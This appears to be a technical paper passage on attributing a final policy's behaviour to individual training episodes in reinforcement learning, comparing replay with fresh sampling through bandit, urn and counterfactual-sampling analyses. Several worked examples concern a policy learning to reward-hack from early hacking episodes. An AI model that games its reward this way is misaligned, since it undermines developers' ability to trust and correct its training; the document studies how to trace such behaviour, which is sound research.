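In general, we cannot recover the future-data term from replay, however much replay we have. Rege considers the most informative case possible, a "replay oracle" that contains the baseline probability of every continuation and its final target at every weight. Rege proves that even this oracle does not determine the total effect or the first-order influence in general.

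The proof uses a family of two-round environments that differ in one number, $\gamma$. The learner's state is also a single number, which starts at 0. Round 1 always produces the same episode, and its update sets the state to $\epsilon$, so the state is 0 at the ordinary weight and −1 after removal. Round 2 produces either a 0 or a 1, with

$$P(1) = \sigma(\gamma\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}}$$

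where $\theta$ is the state at the start of the round. The learner then replaces its state with the outcome, and the target is the final state.

In a baseline run the state is 0 at the start of round 2, so outcomes 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2 whatever $\gamma$ is. If we force an outcome, the final target equals that outcome at every weight, so every replay response is flat. The replay oracle is therefore the same for every environment in the family.

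With fresh sampling, the expected target is $\sigma(\gamma\epsilon)$. The influence is its rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$, which is $\gamma/4$ because the slope of $\sigma$ at 0 is 1/4. The influence is therefore 1 when $\gamma = 4$, 0 when $\gamma = 0$ and −1 when $\gamma = -4$. The total effects of removal in these three environments are −0.48, 0 and +0.48. No formula that uses only the replay oracle can be right in all three, because the formula would receive the same input each time.

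A simplified case of reward hacking has the same structure. Suppose a policy trained on an early hack hacks in 2% of its answers in the next round, compared with 1% if we remove that episode. Suppose also that the final policy hacks if and only if the next batch of 64 answers contains at least one hack. Replay gives an effect of exactly zero on any recorded batch, because removing the episode does not change whether that batch contains a hack. With fresh sampling, removing the episode lowers the chance of at least one hack from 73% to 47%, so the total effect is about −0.25. Calculating this effect requires the 1% rate, which replaying the baseline runs does not provide.

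The theorem rules out a method that finds the total effect in every environment from only baseline probabilities and replay results. More recorded runs, more computing power or a more accurate approximation of replay would not supply the missing information, which is how the later data change when the learner changes. In a particular environment, replay may still come close to the total effect, as it does in Rege's family when $\gamma$ is near 0.

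The theorem also allows methods that use additional information. Developers who train a policy can usually compute the probability that an altered version of it would assign to any recorded action. When the learner affects later data only through its actions, these probabilities can be enough to recover the total effect by reweighting recorded runs. In the hacking example, reweighting would supply the missing 1%.

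Another option is to collect new data under changed models. For models that affect their own training data, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a method that moves each parameter slightly up and then slightly down, and collects data under every altered model. This would be impractical for a network with billions of parameters. But to measure one episode's effect, we only need to change the policy in the direction that removing the episode moves it. Removal runs do this, making the full change instead of a small one.

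### How large the term is in practice

The bandit examples show what can happen, but there is little evidence on how much changed data matter in realistic training. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested their estimator with and without a term for changed sampling.

On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they retrained 32 times without each of 100 random sets of 4,096 samples, letting the altered policies collect their own data. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects on Ant was 0.191 without the sampling term and 0.192 with it, and on HalfCheetah it was 0.218 both ways. These correlations are low, so neither version predicted the effects well. Including the sampling term barely changed them, which suggests that the estimated term was very small compared with the rest.

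In their FrozenLake experiment with single records, the correlation with retraining was 0.687 with the term and 0.461 without it, which suggests that the term matters. But the lower figure had a standard error of 0.161, and a simpler gradient score that ignores later training reached 0.538. The improvement may be real, but the experiment was too small to measure it well.

Liu and colleagues point out that FrozenLake had a much higher learning rate and a much flatter loss than the robot tasks. The learning rates are hard to compare because the robots trained with Adam and FrozenLake with plain gradient descent. The KL penalty may be another reason for the difference. It keeps each new policy close to the old one, which limits how much the later data can change, and the listed settings include it for both robots but not for FrozenLake. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling term becomes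 dominant. The experiment lasted only two rounds in all three tasks, so an altered policy could change only one batch of data.

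## How an episode's effect grows, fades or reverses over later rounds

The change that an episode makes to the policy passes through every later update, and each altered policy then collects altered data. Rege bounds how far this process can drive fresh sampling and replay apart. The future-data term is at most

$$B\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}\rho_u\Bigr)\,L_s\,\Delta_s$$

in size, where $B$ is the most that the episode's own update can shift the learner's state per unit of weight. Each later round $s$ then contributes a product of three factors.

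The product of the $\rho_u$ measures how the parameter change propagates. Each $\rho_u$ is the largest factor by which the update of round $u$ can stretch a small difference between two learners. After 50 rounds, a difference falls to about 0.5% of its original size if every update shrinks it by 10%, and grows to about 117 times its original size if every update stretches it by 10%.

$L_s$ measures how much the probabilities of round $s$'s possible data change when the learner's state changes slightly. $\Delta_s$ is the gap between the highest and lowest expected final target that round $s$'s data can lead to, so it is large when a single batch can decide the outcome of training.

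In the bandit where replay gave the wrong sign, all three factors were large. The first win doubled the probability of a left pull in round 2, and that pull largely determined the final $p$.

### Small steps

For the two-lever bandit, Rege turns the bound into a theorem about small learning rates. Suppose that $p$ always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and, for simplicity, that the learning rate has a constant value $\eta$ no larger than $c/(1-c)$. With $n$ rounds still to come after the episode, the gap between the first-order influence and its replay part is at most

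$$\frac{L_F}{c^3}\left(\frac{n\eta}{4}\right)^2$$

where $L_F$ is the steepest slope of the target as a function of $p$. The gap is therefore of order $\eta^2$.

The proof follows a small difference in log-odds through the later rounds of a recorded run. A win on the left lever multiplies the difference by $1-\eta(1-p)/p$, a win on the right multiplies it by $1-\eta p/(1-p)$, and a pull with no reward leaves it unchanged. The cap on the learning rate keeps both factors between 0 and 1, so the difference can't grow or change sign. In the bandit with the wrong sign, the round-2 learning rate was 2 and $p$ was 1/2, so both factors were −1, which made the first-order replay response negative.

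One factor of $\eta$ in the bound comes from the episode's own update, which changes the later data only slightly. The other comes from the later updates, which can move the target only a little whatever data they use. Halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter, but only if the number of rounds, $n$, stays the same. In practice, smaller steps usually mean more rounds, and the bound grows with $n^2$. With $c=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $p$ as the target, the bound reaches 0.63 after ten rounds, although one win moves $p$ by at most about 0.025.

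The bound is loose, but the gap really can become large over a long run. Suppose both levers always pay 1 and the target is the final log-odds of the left lever. With fresh sampling, a left pull raises the log-odds by $\eta/p$ and happens with probability $p$, while a right pull lowers them by $\eta/(1-p)$ and happens with probability $1-p$. These cancel on average, so whatever an early win adds to the expected log-odds stays there for the rest of training. Under replay, the average factor per round is

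$$p\Bigl(1-\eta\,\frac{1-p}{p}\Bigr)+(1-p)\Bigl(1-\eta\,\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)=1-\eta$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, the replay influence therefore falls to 90% of its initial size after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Replay is a good approximation over 10 rounds, as the theorem suggests, but misses nearly all of the effect over a few hundred.

Practical training may violate the theorem's conditions. A policy's probabilities rarely stay away from 0 and 1. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens must give most of them a probability below 1/100,000, and training usually aims to make good answers nearly certain. Training also takes many rounds. In the robot tasks of Liu and colleagues, full runs on Ant and HalfCheetah lasted 500 rounds. Finally, differences shrink here because of this bandit's update rule, and nothing guarantees that they would shrink for a neural network.

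Liu and colleagues prove a more general bound. When steps are small, the ratio of the sampling effect to the rest of the influence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their theorem assumes plain gradient descent with a learning rate that falls as $1/h$, where $h$ is the number of rounds since the episode. No single schedule can satisfy this for episodes from different rounds. The theorem also requires the learning rate in the first later round, times the number of gradient steps in that round, times the curvature of the loss, to be below 1. On Ant, they measured a curvature of about 2,400 at a learning rate of 0.0001. Their listed settings make 20 passes over each batch, which means at least 20 gradient steps per round, so the product is at least 4.8. The comparison is rough because they trained on Ant with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, but the theorem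 doesn't explain why the sampling effect was so small there.

### An urn as a toy model of self-reinforcement

A toy model with no neural network shows how an effect can last forever even though nothing rewards it. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. In each round we draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same color. The share of red balls represents the policy, and the added ball represents the update.

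Suppose the first draw is red, so the urn now holds two red balls and one blue. On average, later draws leave the red share where it is. If the share is $x$ and the urn holds $m$ balls, the expected share after the next draw is

$$\frac{xm+x}{m+1}=x$$

The expected final share is therefore 2/3. If we remove the ball that the first draw added, the urn is back to one red and one blue, and the expected final share is 1/2. The total effect of removing the ball is −1/6, regardless of how many draws follow.

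Under fixed-history replay, we take out that ball but add the same later balls as before. If the recorded urn has a blue share of $y$ after $n$ draws, removing the ball changes the red share by $-y/(n+1)$. The average $y$ is 1/3, so the average replay effect is −1/6 after the first draw, about −0.003 after 100 draws, and zero in the limit. The effect shrinks because one ball is a smaller part of a fuller urn, but with fresh draws the first ball also affects the colors of later balls.

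Later draws have smaller effects. Before draw $k$ the urn holds $k+1$ balls. If a share $x$ of them is red and the draw is red, the added ball raises the share by

$$\frac{x(k+1)+1}{k+2}-x=\frac{1-x}{k+2}$$

Later draws don't change the expected share, so this is also the size of the total effect. With $x=1/2$, the effect is 1/6 for the first draw, 1/24 for the tenth and 1/200 for the 98th, so it falls roughly as $1/k$.

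This decline happens because the number of balls grows, which acts like a falling learning rate. Many training runs use a constant rate instead. If each draw moved the red share $x$ a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the color drawn, the expected share would again stay the same, but a red draw would add $\eta(1-x)$ no matter how late it came. An episode's effect would then shrink only as the policy became nearly deterministic.

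### Nothing changes in the data until an action flips

Actions in the urn, the bandit and a language model are discrete, so a slightly different policy usually takes the same action. We can see this by giving a baseline run and a removal run the same random numbers (shared seeds). In the urn, we pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each draw and draw red if the number is below the red share. After a red first draw, the red share is 2/3 in the baseline urn and 1/2 in the removal urn. The second draws differ only if the random number falls between these values, which happens one time in six.

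When a draw flips, the baseline urn gains a red ball and the removal urn gains a blue one. If no draw ever flips, the two shares move closer together, as they do under replay. Occasional flips widen the difference again, always in the same direction, and keep its average at 1/6.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose that removing an episode gives each sampled token a one-in-a-million chance of being different, and that the next round consists of 512 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The chance that at least one token differs is about 40%. In the other 60% of cases, the runs with and without the episode train on identical batches in that round. Their parameters still differ slightly, so their tokens can differ in the round after that. If the chance stays at 40% per round, about 92% of pairs of runs will have sampled at least one different token within five rounds.

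Two runs with shared seeds can therefore barely differ for several rounds and then suddenly diverge. If they end before any flip, the result will look like replay and provide no information about the future-data term. The expected effect still changes smoothly with the episode's weight because it averages over many pairs of runs and smaller changes in weight make flips rarer.

### Early commitment to a poor action

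Neither color in the urn is better, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that early draws can also fix a policy on an action that is clearly worse. The experiment used the natural policy gradient, which, like Rege's bandit learner, divides the step for a sampled action by that action's probability. The better arm paid 1 and the worse arm 0, and the algorithm subtracted a reference value of −1 from each reward, so choosing even the worse arm made it more likely to be chosen again. (This reference value is usually called a baseline, but it is unrelated to baseline runs.) In 100 runs of 200 steps each, the share that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes.

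One early pull can double the chance that the policy here never pulls the better arm. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts at 50–50, a first pull on the worse arm lowers the better arm's probability from 50% to 27%. The policy then has a 48% chance of never pulling the better arm, compared with 24% if we remove that first pull.

Chung and colleagues call this a vicious cycle in which bad updates lead to worse policies, which lead to worse updates. The cycle also appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the farthest room and two lesser goals were closer. With a low enough reference value, the agent became stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

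*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition for when this can happen. It depends on how fast the probability of choosing any other action falls while a run keeps sampling the same poor action. If that probability falls as $1/k$, where $k$ counts the rounds, its sum over all rounds is infinite and the run is certain to try another action eventually. If it falls as $1/k^2$, the sum is finite and there is some chance that the run never tries another action.

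Mei and colleagues call this exponent the *committal rate*. They prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The natural policy gradient without a reference value has an infinite rate, since the probability of every other action falls exponentially, and it can settle permanently on any action. In a broad class of algorithms that aren't given the best action in advance, no algorithm with a chance of converging faster than $1/k$ is guaranteed to reach that action.

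Mei and colleagues suggest that PPO's relation to the natural policy gradient explains why the same algorithm can perform very differently with different random seeds. If they are right, some early episodes in practical runs should have large and permanent total effects. But their proofs cover only rewards without noise and don't settle how PPO's limits on each update would alter these effects.

The result also depends heavily on the reference value subtracted from each reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy if this value is the policy's average reward, because subtracting it makes the updates less aggressive. PPO and GRPO both subtract an estimate of that average, so they probably commit to an action less readily than the algorithms in these examples.

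### When later exploration corrects the loss

An early episode loses its influence if the learner keeps trying every action. Chung and colleagues prove this for a learner that draws its actions from a separate exploring policy and corrects its updates for the difference between the two policies. If the exploring policy's smallest action probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{k}$, the learner converges to the best action whatever happened early on. The baseline and removal runs then converge to the same policy, so the total effect of any single episode goes to zero as training gets longer.

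The same thing happens in the urn if we add a ball only after red draws, as if blue draws were never rewarded. The red share then approaches 1 with or without the first ball, though more slowly without it.

A real run may stop before the correction happens. The plain policy gradient converges to the better arm in theory, but Chung and colleagues found in experiments that it could stay stuck near the worse one when the reference value was negative. An early pull can therefore have a large total effect when training ends, even if that effect would have vanished with more rounds.

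Under GRPO, losing an early success could delay learning for a long time, because a group of eight failures produces no update. If the policy finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. How many rounds the delay lasts depends on how many groups each round has and whether training on other problems improves the same skill.

### Effects that change sign

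An episode can also help at first and do harm later. The three-armed bandit that Chung and colleagues used has rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and its policy starts with probabilities of about 0.6%, 11.9% and 87.6%. Suppose the first pull is on the middle arm. With their step size of 0.025 and no reference value, the update raises the average reward from 0.089 to 0.100 by making the zero-reward arm less likely, but it also makes the best arm slightly less likely. If the policy then settles on the middle arm in runs where it would otherwise have found the best one, the pull lowers the final reward by 0.3 in each of those runs. Removing the pull would lower the average reward in the next round but could raise it at the end of training.

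Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two samples from LunarLander, the lunar-landing simulator, which were harmful at first but helpful later. They removed single time steps from training and followed the effect over increasing numbers of rounds. They describe such samples as stabilizing the lander. They also found that short-term scores tend to overrate the long-term value of time steps near the end of an episode.

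These results are limited evidence about total effects. The two samples are illustrations, and Liu and colleagues do not say how often signs change overall. Their definition of influence includes fresh sampling, but they do not state whether these runs used it. They normally build the measure of reward from episodes of the policy at the end of the stretch, so the measure may have changed with the number of rounds, which could explain part of the sign change.

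The sign and size of an episode's effect can depend on the number of rounds even when the later data stay fixed. In a separate comparison over one to five rounds, which used recorded episodes, Liu and colleagues found that a simple one-round gradient score agreed closely with retraining after one round but did not capture the effect over more rounds. Cutting the fresh sampling short or stopping the runs early to save computing power can therefore give the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

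## What the difference means when the runs share no later episodes

Once a baseline run and a removal run have taken different actions, their later episodes no longer correspond. The twelfth answer of round 40 may respond to the same mathematics problem in both runs, but a different policy generated it in each, so the difference between the two rewards would mostly reflect chance. The meaningful comparison is between the ranges of final policies that training produces with and without the episode.

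### A shift in what training tends to produce

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. An item's influence is the change in that distribution when the item is removed from the dataset. They study fixed datasets, where the randomness comes from the starting parameters and the choice of batches. In our case the starting point is the restored learner, and the randomness also comes from the actions and the environment in later rounds.

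They suggest three ways to measure the difference: comparing means, comparing variances, and computing the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far we would have to move the outcomes of one set of runs to match the other's. The total effect is a difference in means.

The measures can disagree about which item matters most. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models to fit a curve to a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and this second point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they looked for images whose removal they predicted would change the variance a lot but the mean very little, and retraining without these images confirmed the prediction.

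An average hacking rate of 10% could mean that every policy hacks in a tenth of its answers, or that a tenth of the policies hack in every answer. The distinction matters to a developer who will deploy only one of the possible final policies.

The urn from the previous section gives an exact example. Suppose an episode adds one ball of each color before the draws begin, so that the urn starts with two of each instead of one. The expected final share of red is 1/2 with or without the episode, so the episode's total effect on the share is zero. But without the episode, every final share is equally likely, while with it the share tends to end nearer 1/2. If a red share above 90% represents a policy that hacks at nearly every opportunity, the episode lowers the probability of such a policy from 10% to 2.8%.

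We can detect this change with a different target. If the target is 1 when the red share ends above 90% and 0 otherwise, the total effect of removal is +0.072. Repeating the calculation with other thresholds shows how the whole distribution changes. This takes no extra training because only the final measurement changes, but rare outcomes are harder to measure precisely.

Existing tests of attribution methods mostly use means. Liu and colleagues, for example, averaged over retraining runs in their robot tests, so their correlations don't show whether the scores would identify samples that make training less predictable.

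### Whether this run would have ended otherwise

A total effect does not establish that this particular run would have ended differently without the episode, which is the stronger claim that someone investigating a finished run often wants to make.

Suppose a policy makes a single pull in a two-lever bandit, choosing the left lever with probability 0.5, and removing an earlier episode lowers this to 0.25. As with the urn, each learner pulls left if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability. The two learners could share this number, draw independent ones, or use opposed ones, where one learner has $u$ and the other has $1-u$.

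| Random numbers | Left in both runs | Left only with the episode | Left only without it | Right in both runs | Different actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Opposed | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

In all three cases, removing the episode lowers the frequency of left pulls by 25 percentage points. But if the recorded run pulled left, the probability that it would have pulled right without the episode is 50% with shared numbers, 75% with independent numbers and 100% with opposed numbers. The cases also differ in whether removing the episode ever causes a left pull.

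More retraining can't settle this, because every run either includes the episode or leaves it out. The runs give us the two frequencies, 50% and 25%, and all three rows of the table fit them.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes the general problem, which is that different structural causal models can agree completely on what tends to happen after an intervention but disagree on what would have happened in one observed case. A structural causal model represents each event as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. To estimate what tends to happen after an intervention, we change a cause and draw new noise. To estimate what would have happened in the observed case, we infer the noise from what did happen, change the cause and recompute the outcome with the same noise.

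They give an example with four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. An intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A simple sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability, and picks the segment that contains a random number. Suppose we observed outcome 2. If the sampler lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number gives outcome 3 after the intervention. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so we could not determine the right order from any data.

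The total effect avoids this problem because it answers the first kind of question. Rege fixes only the prefix and requires no inference about the noise in later rounds.

The two frequencies limit what can be claimed about a single run. Suppose a share $p$ of baseline runs and a share $q$ of removal runs end with a policy that hacks. If the recorded run hacked, the probability that it would not have hacked without the episode is at least $(p-q)/p$, or 0 if that is negative, and at most $(1-q)/p$, or 1 if that exceeds 1. The lower limit holds because at most a share $q$ of all runs can still hack after removal, and the upper limit holds because only a share $1-q$ can end without hacking.

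The limits can be narrow or too wide to be useful. In the earlier example, where hacking fell from 90% to 40% of runs, the limits are 56% and 67%, so the episode was probably necessary for the recorded hack under any pairing. If the hacking rate is 50% both with and without the episode, the total effect is zero and the limits are 0 and 100%.

### Fixing a convention

Even for a computer program, we need a convention for deciding what would have happened without the episode. If we saved the random seed, we can rerun the program without the episode and get a definite answer, but that answer depends on details that have nothing to do with learning, such as the order in which the sampler lists the tokens.

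It also depends on how many random numbers the program has already used. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) points out that reusing a seed is not enough when the two inputs differ in length, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. In a training run, one extra token in an answer could shift the random numbers for everything the program samples afterwards.

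They save the state of the random number generator at each token position and use a Gumbel-max sampler. The sampler adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each possible token, then chooses the token with the highest sum. Drawing from this distribution ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. To find the paired outcome, we keep the random numbers and change the probabilities.

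Gumbel-max satisfies what Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention raises the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$. In the example with four outcomes, outcome 2 therefore cannot change to outcome 3, because the probability of outcome 3 fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same. It remains outcome 2 with probability 77% and changes to outcome 4 with probability 23%. With only two outcomes, as in the bandit, Gumbel-max gives the same result as shared numbers.

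The convention is also easy to adopt. The default sampler for discrete choices in PyTorch, a widely used library, already follows it, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

A fixed convention lets people compare individual cases. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and compared the treatment policy that produced the data with a new one. Standard evaluation methods favored the new policy, although it was much worse. The paired outcomes made the new policy look just as good, but they also identified specific patients who had died and would probably have lived under the new policy, according to the model. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. This exposed the flaw in the model, which had no information about glucose.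 A researcher could likewise read a baseline run next to its paired removal run and look for the first answer that differs.

Paired text may still diverge quickly. Chatzi and colleagues had a language model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve and generated the rest again with the same random numbers. The new version matched the original word for word at first, but by the end Lyra was alone, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

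Gumbel-max is only one of many conventions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max always makes the observed token more likely in the paired outcome. In the bandit, removing the episode lowers the probability of a left pull to 25%, but given that the recorded run pulled left, the probability under Gumbel-max is 50%. The convention therefore favors the conclusion that the run would have gone the same way.

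Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object that Gumbel-max can also produce implausible results. In their example, two outcomes have ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and both could have occurred in the observed case but neither did. Gumbel-max changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. They argue that an outcome that could have happened but didn't should not become more likely in the counterfactual. Adding this requirement to counterfactual stability leaves the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. Without either assumption, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

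They recommend calculating bounds over all causal models that fit the data, as we did for hacking. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends such bounds to cases where the probabilities are also uncertain, as they are when we estimate $p$ and $q$ from a limited number of runs.

The pairing convention does not change the total effect, which is a difference in means, as long as each run follows the correct probabilities on its own. Shared seeds can even make the effect easier to measure. But the convention can change other summaries. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the share of head-to-head comparisons that one language model wins can depend on whether the models share random numbers, even with unlimited data. Likewise, a claim that the removal run did worse in 80% of pairs means little without the pairing convention.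 In the bandit, if pulling left is better, the removal run does worse in 25%, 37.5% or 50% of pairs, depending on the convention.

### Why the recorded run is a poor comparison

Comparing the removal runs with the recorded run instead of with baseline runs would save about half the computing, but it can give badly misleading results.

Suppose a training recipe produces a hacking policy in 5% of runs, and we investigate a run in which it did. We pick an early episode that had no effect on the update, for example because its advantage was zero. Removing it doesn't change the update, so about 5% of the removal runs hack if nothing else in the prefix made hacking more likely. Compared with the recorded run, removing the episode appears to lower the probability of hacking from 1 to 0.05, an effect of −0.95. We would get the same result for every other early episode that had no effect on the update.

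The same error occurs with reward. If the recorded run was lucky, most removal runs end with a lower reward, so every removal looks harmful. Let $F_{\text{rec}}$ be the recorded run's final target, $m_t$ the expected target over baseline runs for round $t$, and $r$ the expected target over removal runs for an episode from that round. Then

$$r - F_{\text{rec}} = (r - m_t) + (m_t - F_{\text{rec}})$$

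The first bracket is the total effect, and the second is an offset that depends on luck. All episodes from one round share the same baseline runs, so they have the same offset. Comparing with the recorded run therefore ranks them correctly, but it doesn't show which helped and which did harm.

Rankings across rounds can be wrong because the offset changes as training proceeds. Suppose the recorded run ended with an average reward of 0.70, while baseline runs from round 5 average 0.60 and those from round 50 average 0.68. An episode from round 5 that had no effect gets a score of −0.10. An episode from round 50 whose removal lowers the reward by 0.05 gets −0.07, so it looks less important than the one that had no effect. The offset tends to shrink in later rounds because less of the run's randomness remains. In the last round there are no later episodes, so the offset is zero apart from any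 randomness in the update.

Published definitions differ in what they subtract. Rege uses the average over baseline runs, while RL-LOO uses the recorded run's own target. If all the removed samples come from the same round, this choice doesn't affect the correlations that Liu and colleagues report, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

RL-LOO's target also depends on the recorded run. Liu and colleagues collect episodes from the recorded run's final policy and measure how strongly another policy favors the actions that worked well in them. They prove that this measure tracks the change in reward when the two policies are very similar. A removal run that found a different but equally good strategy could score badly, and fresh sampling makes such differences more likely.

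The recorded run can serve as one of the baseline runs if we chose it without regard to how it ended, because it is then a draw from the same distribution as the others. A run that we investigate because it ended in hacking doesn't qualify.

### Effects that pass through later episodes

An early episode's total effect includes any change it causes in what the policy learns from later episodes. In Pearl's terms, the total effect combines a direct effect, which replay measures, with an indirect effect through the later data.

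Chatzi and colleagues measured total and direct effects when they tested a language model for bias in fictional census records. They changed a person's sex and looked at how their income changed. The effect varied more from person to person when the model also rewrote other attributes, such as occupation, than when those attributes stayed fixed.

In reinforcement learning, most of an episode's total effect can be indirect. Suppose an early hack makes hacking slightly more common in the next round, and training then rewards hundreds of further hacks. The first hack may have changed the parameters very little, and the later ones may account for nearly all of what the policy learned. The first hack's total effect can still be large because the later hacks would not have occurred without it. The total effect is useful for finding where intervening would have prevented the behavior, but it doesn't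 measure how much the policy learned from the episode itself.

It also means that total effects are not shares of responsibility that add up to a whole. If hack A in round 3 is the only reason that hack B occurs in round 4, and the final policy hacks only if it trained on B, then removing either hack lowers the probability of hacking from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to −2, although the probability can't fall by more than 1.

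We can't correct for this by removing A and B together, because once we remove A and sample fresh data, B never happens. The effect of B applies only to a learner that has already trained on A.

We can remove two episodes together if they come from the same round, but the opposite problem can occur in this case. Suppose a batch contains two hacks, A and B. In the next round, the policy hacks in 4% of its answers if it trained on both A and B, 2% if it trained on only one of them, and 0.01% if it trained on neither. Suppose the final policy hacks if and only if that next batch of 512 answers contains at least one hack.

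| Episodes kept | Probability that the final policy hacks |
|---|---|
| A and B | More than 99.99% |
| Only A or only B | More than 99.99% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing either hack alone has almost no effect, but removing both lowers the probability by 95 percentage points. Someone who removed one episode at a time would conclude that neither mattered. When the policy already shows a behavior several times per batch, there may be no single episode with a large effect on it.

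We can make effects within a batch add up by averaging each episode's effect over all the orders in which we could remove the episodes. This average is the Shapley value, and it would give each of the two hacks about half of the 95 points. But the number of combinations of episodes we would have to retrain on doubles with each additional episode.

Non-additive effects also complicate tests of attribution scores. Because the effect of a single sample is hard to distinguish from noise, Liu and colleagues removed large sets of samples in their robot tests and compared each set's effect with the sum of its samples' scores. They note that this comparison assumes effects roughly add up. In a batch with many redundant episodes, even perfectly accurate scores for single removals could sum to a poor prediction of the set's effect.

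One set of effects does add up across rounds. If we replace the whole batch of round $t$ with a fresh batch from the same policy and continue with fresh sampling, the expected target is $m_{t-1}$, the average over runs that start just after the previous round. The effect of the replacement is therefore $m_{t-1} - m_t$. When we add these effects over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $m_0 - F_{\text{rec}}$, where $m_0$ is the expected target before training starts. This assumes that the update itself involves no chance. If complete reruns average 0.58 and the recorded run ended at 0.70, the effects add up to −0.12. They divide the run's good luck among its rounds, but they leave out what the policy would have learned anyway.

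## How many runs are needed and what they cost

Results vary between runs from the same prefix, and the more they vary, the more runs it takes to measure an episode's total effect.

### Why runs from the same prefix differ

The main cause is action sampling, since two copies of the same language model soon write different answers to the same problem. In a game or simulator, the environment often adds randomness too, such as a random starting position. The order of the tasks and the division of each batch into minibatches are also usually random. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to find items on a screen, three GRPO runs began from identical parameters, and the seed controlled which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order, and the sampling of the answers.

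Numerical error also contributes. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this order changes with the number of requests the software processes together. In one of its tests, 50 trials that should have produced the same output produced 18 different ones. Two outputs are usually identical until rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses the position of this first difference as a measure of reproducibility.

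*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that PPO runs can differ even with fixed seeds because of the underlying software. LMSYS obtained two identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the routines it used slowed text generation by about 34% on average.

Baseline and removal runs are meant to be independent draws, so they don't have to be reproducible. But both sets should use the same software and hardware, because numerical differences can change the average as well as the spread. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports lower reward over 100 steps when the sampling and training software used different numerical routines. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), training leveled off at a pass rate of 0.61 instead of 0.52 when the model's last layer used more precise arithmetic. A difference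 that large between the two sets of runs would hide the effect of almost any episode.

### How far language-model runs spread

High variance is an old problem in reinforcement learning, for which Liu and colleagues cite Henderson, Islam and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018). Recent papers on language models usually repeat a run only three or four times. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *QLPO* (2026) and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) did so with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that take several steps, among other tasks, and *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. These are their results for GRPO, where SD is the standard deviation between runs:

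| Work | Target | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Average score on six benchmarks | 3 | 58.9, SD 0.44 |
| *QLPO* | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | 3 | 68.7%, SD 0.5 |
| *QLPO* | Average length of response | 3 | 9,256, SD 1,076 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME problems solved in one attempt | 3 | 8.4%, 7.6%, 8.7% |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 3 | 43.3%, 47.8%, 44.4% |
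| *Never Stop Thinking* | Accuracy on multi-step questions | 3 | 64%, SD 6 |
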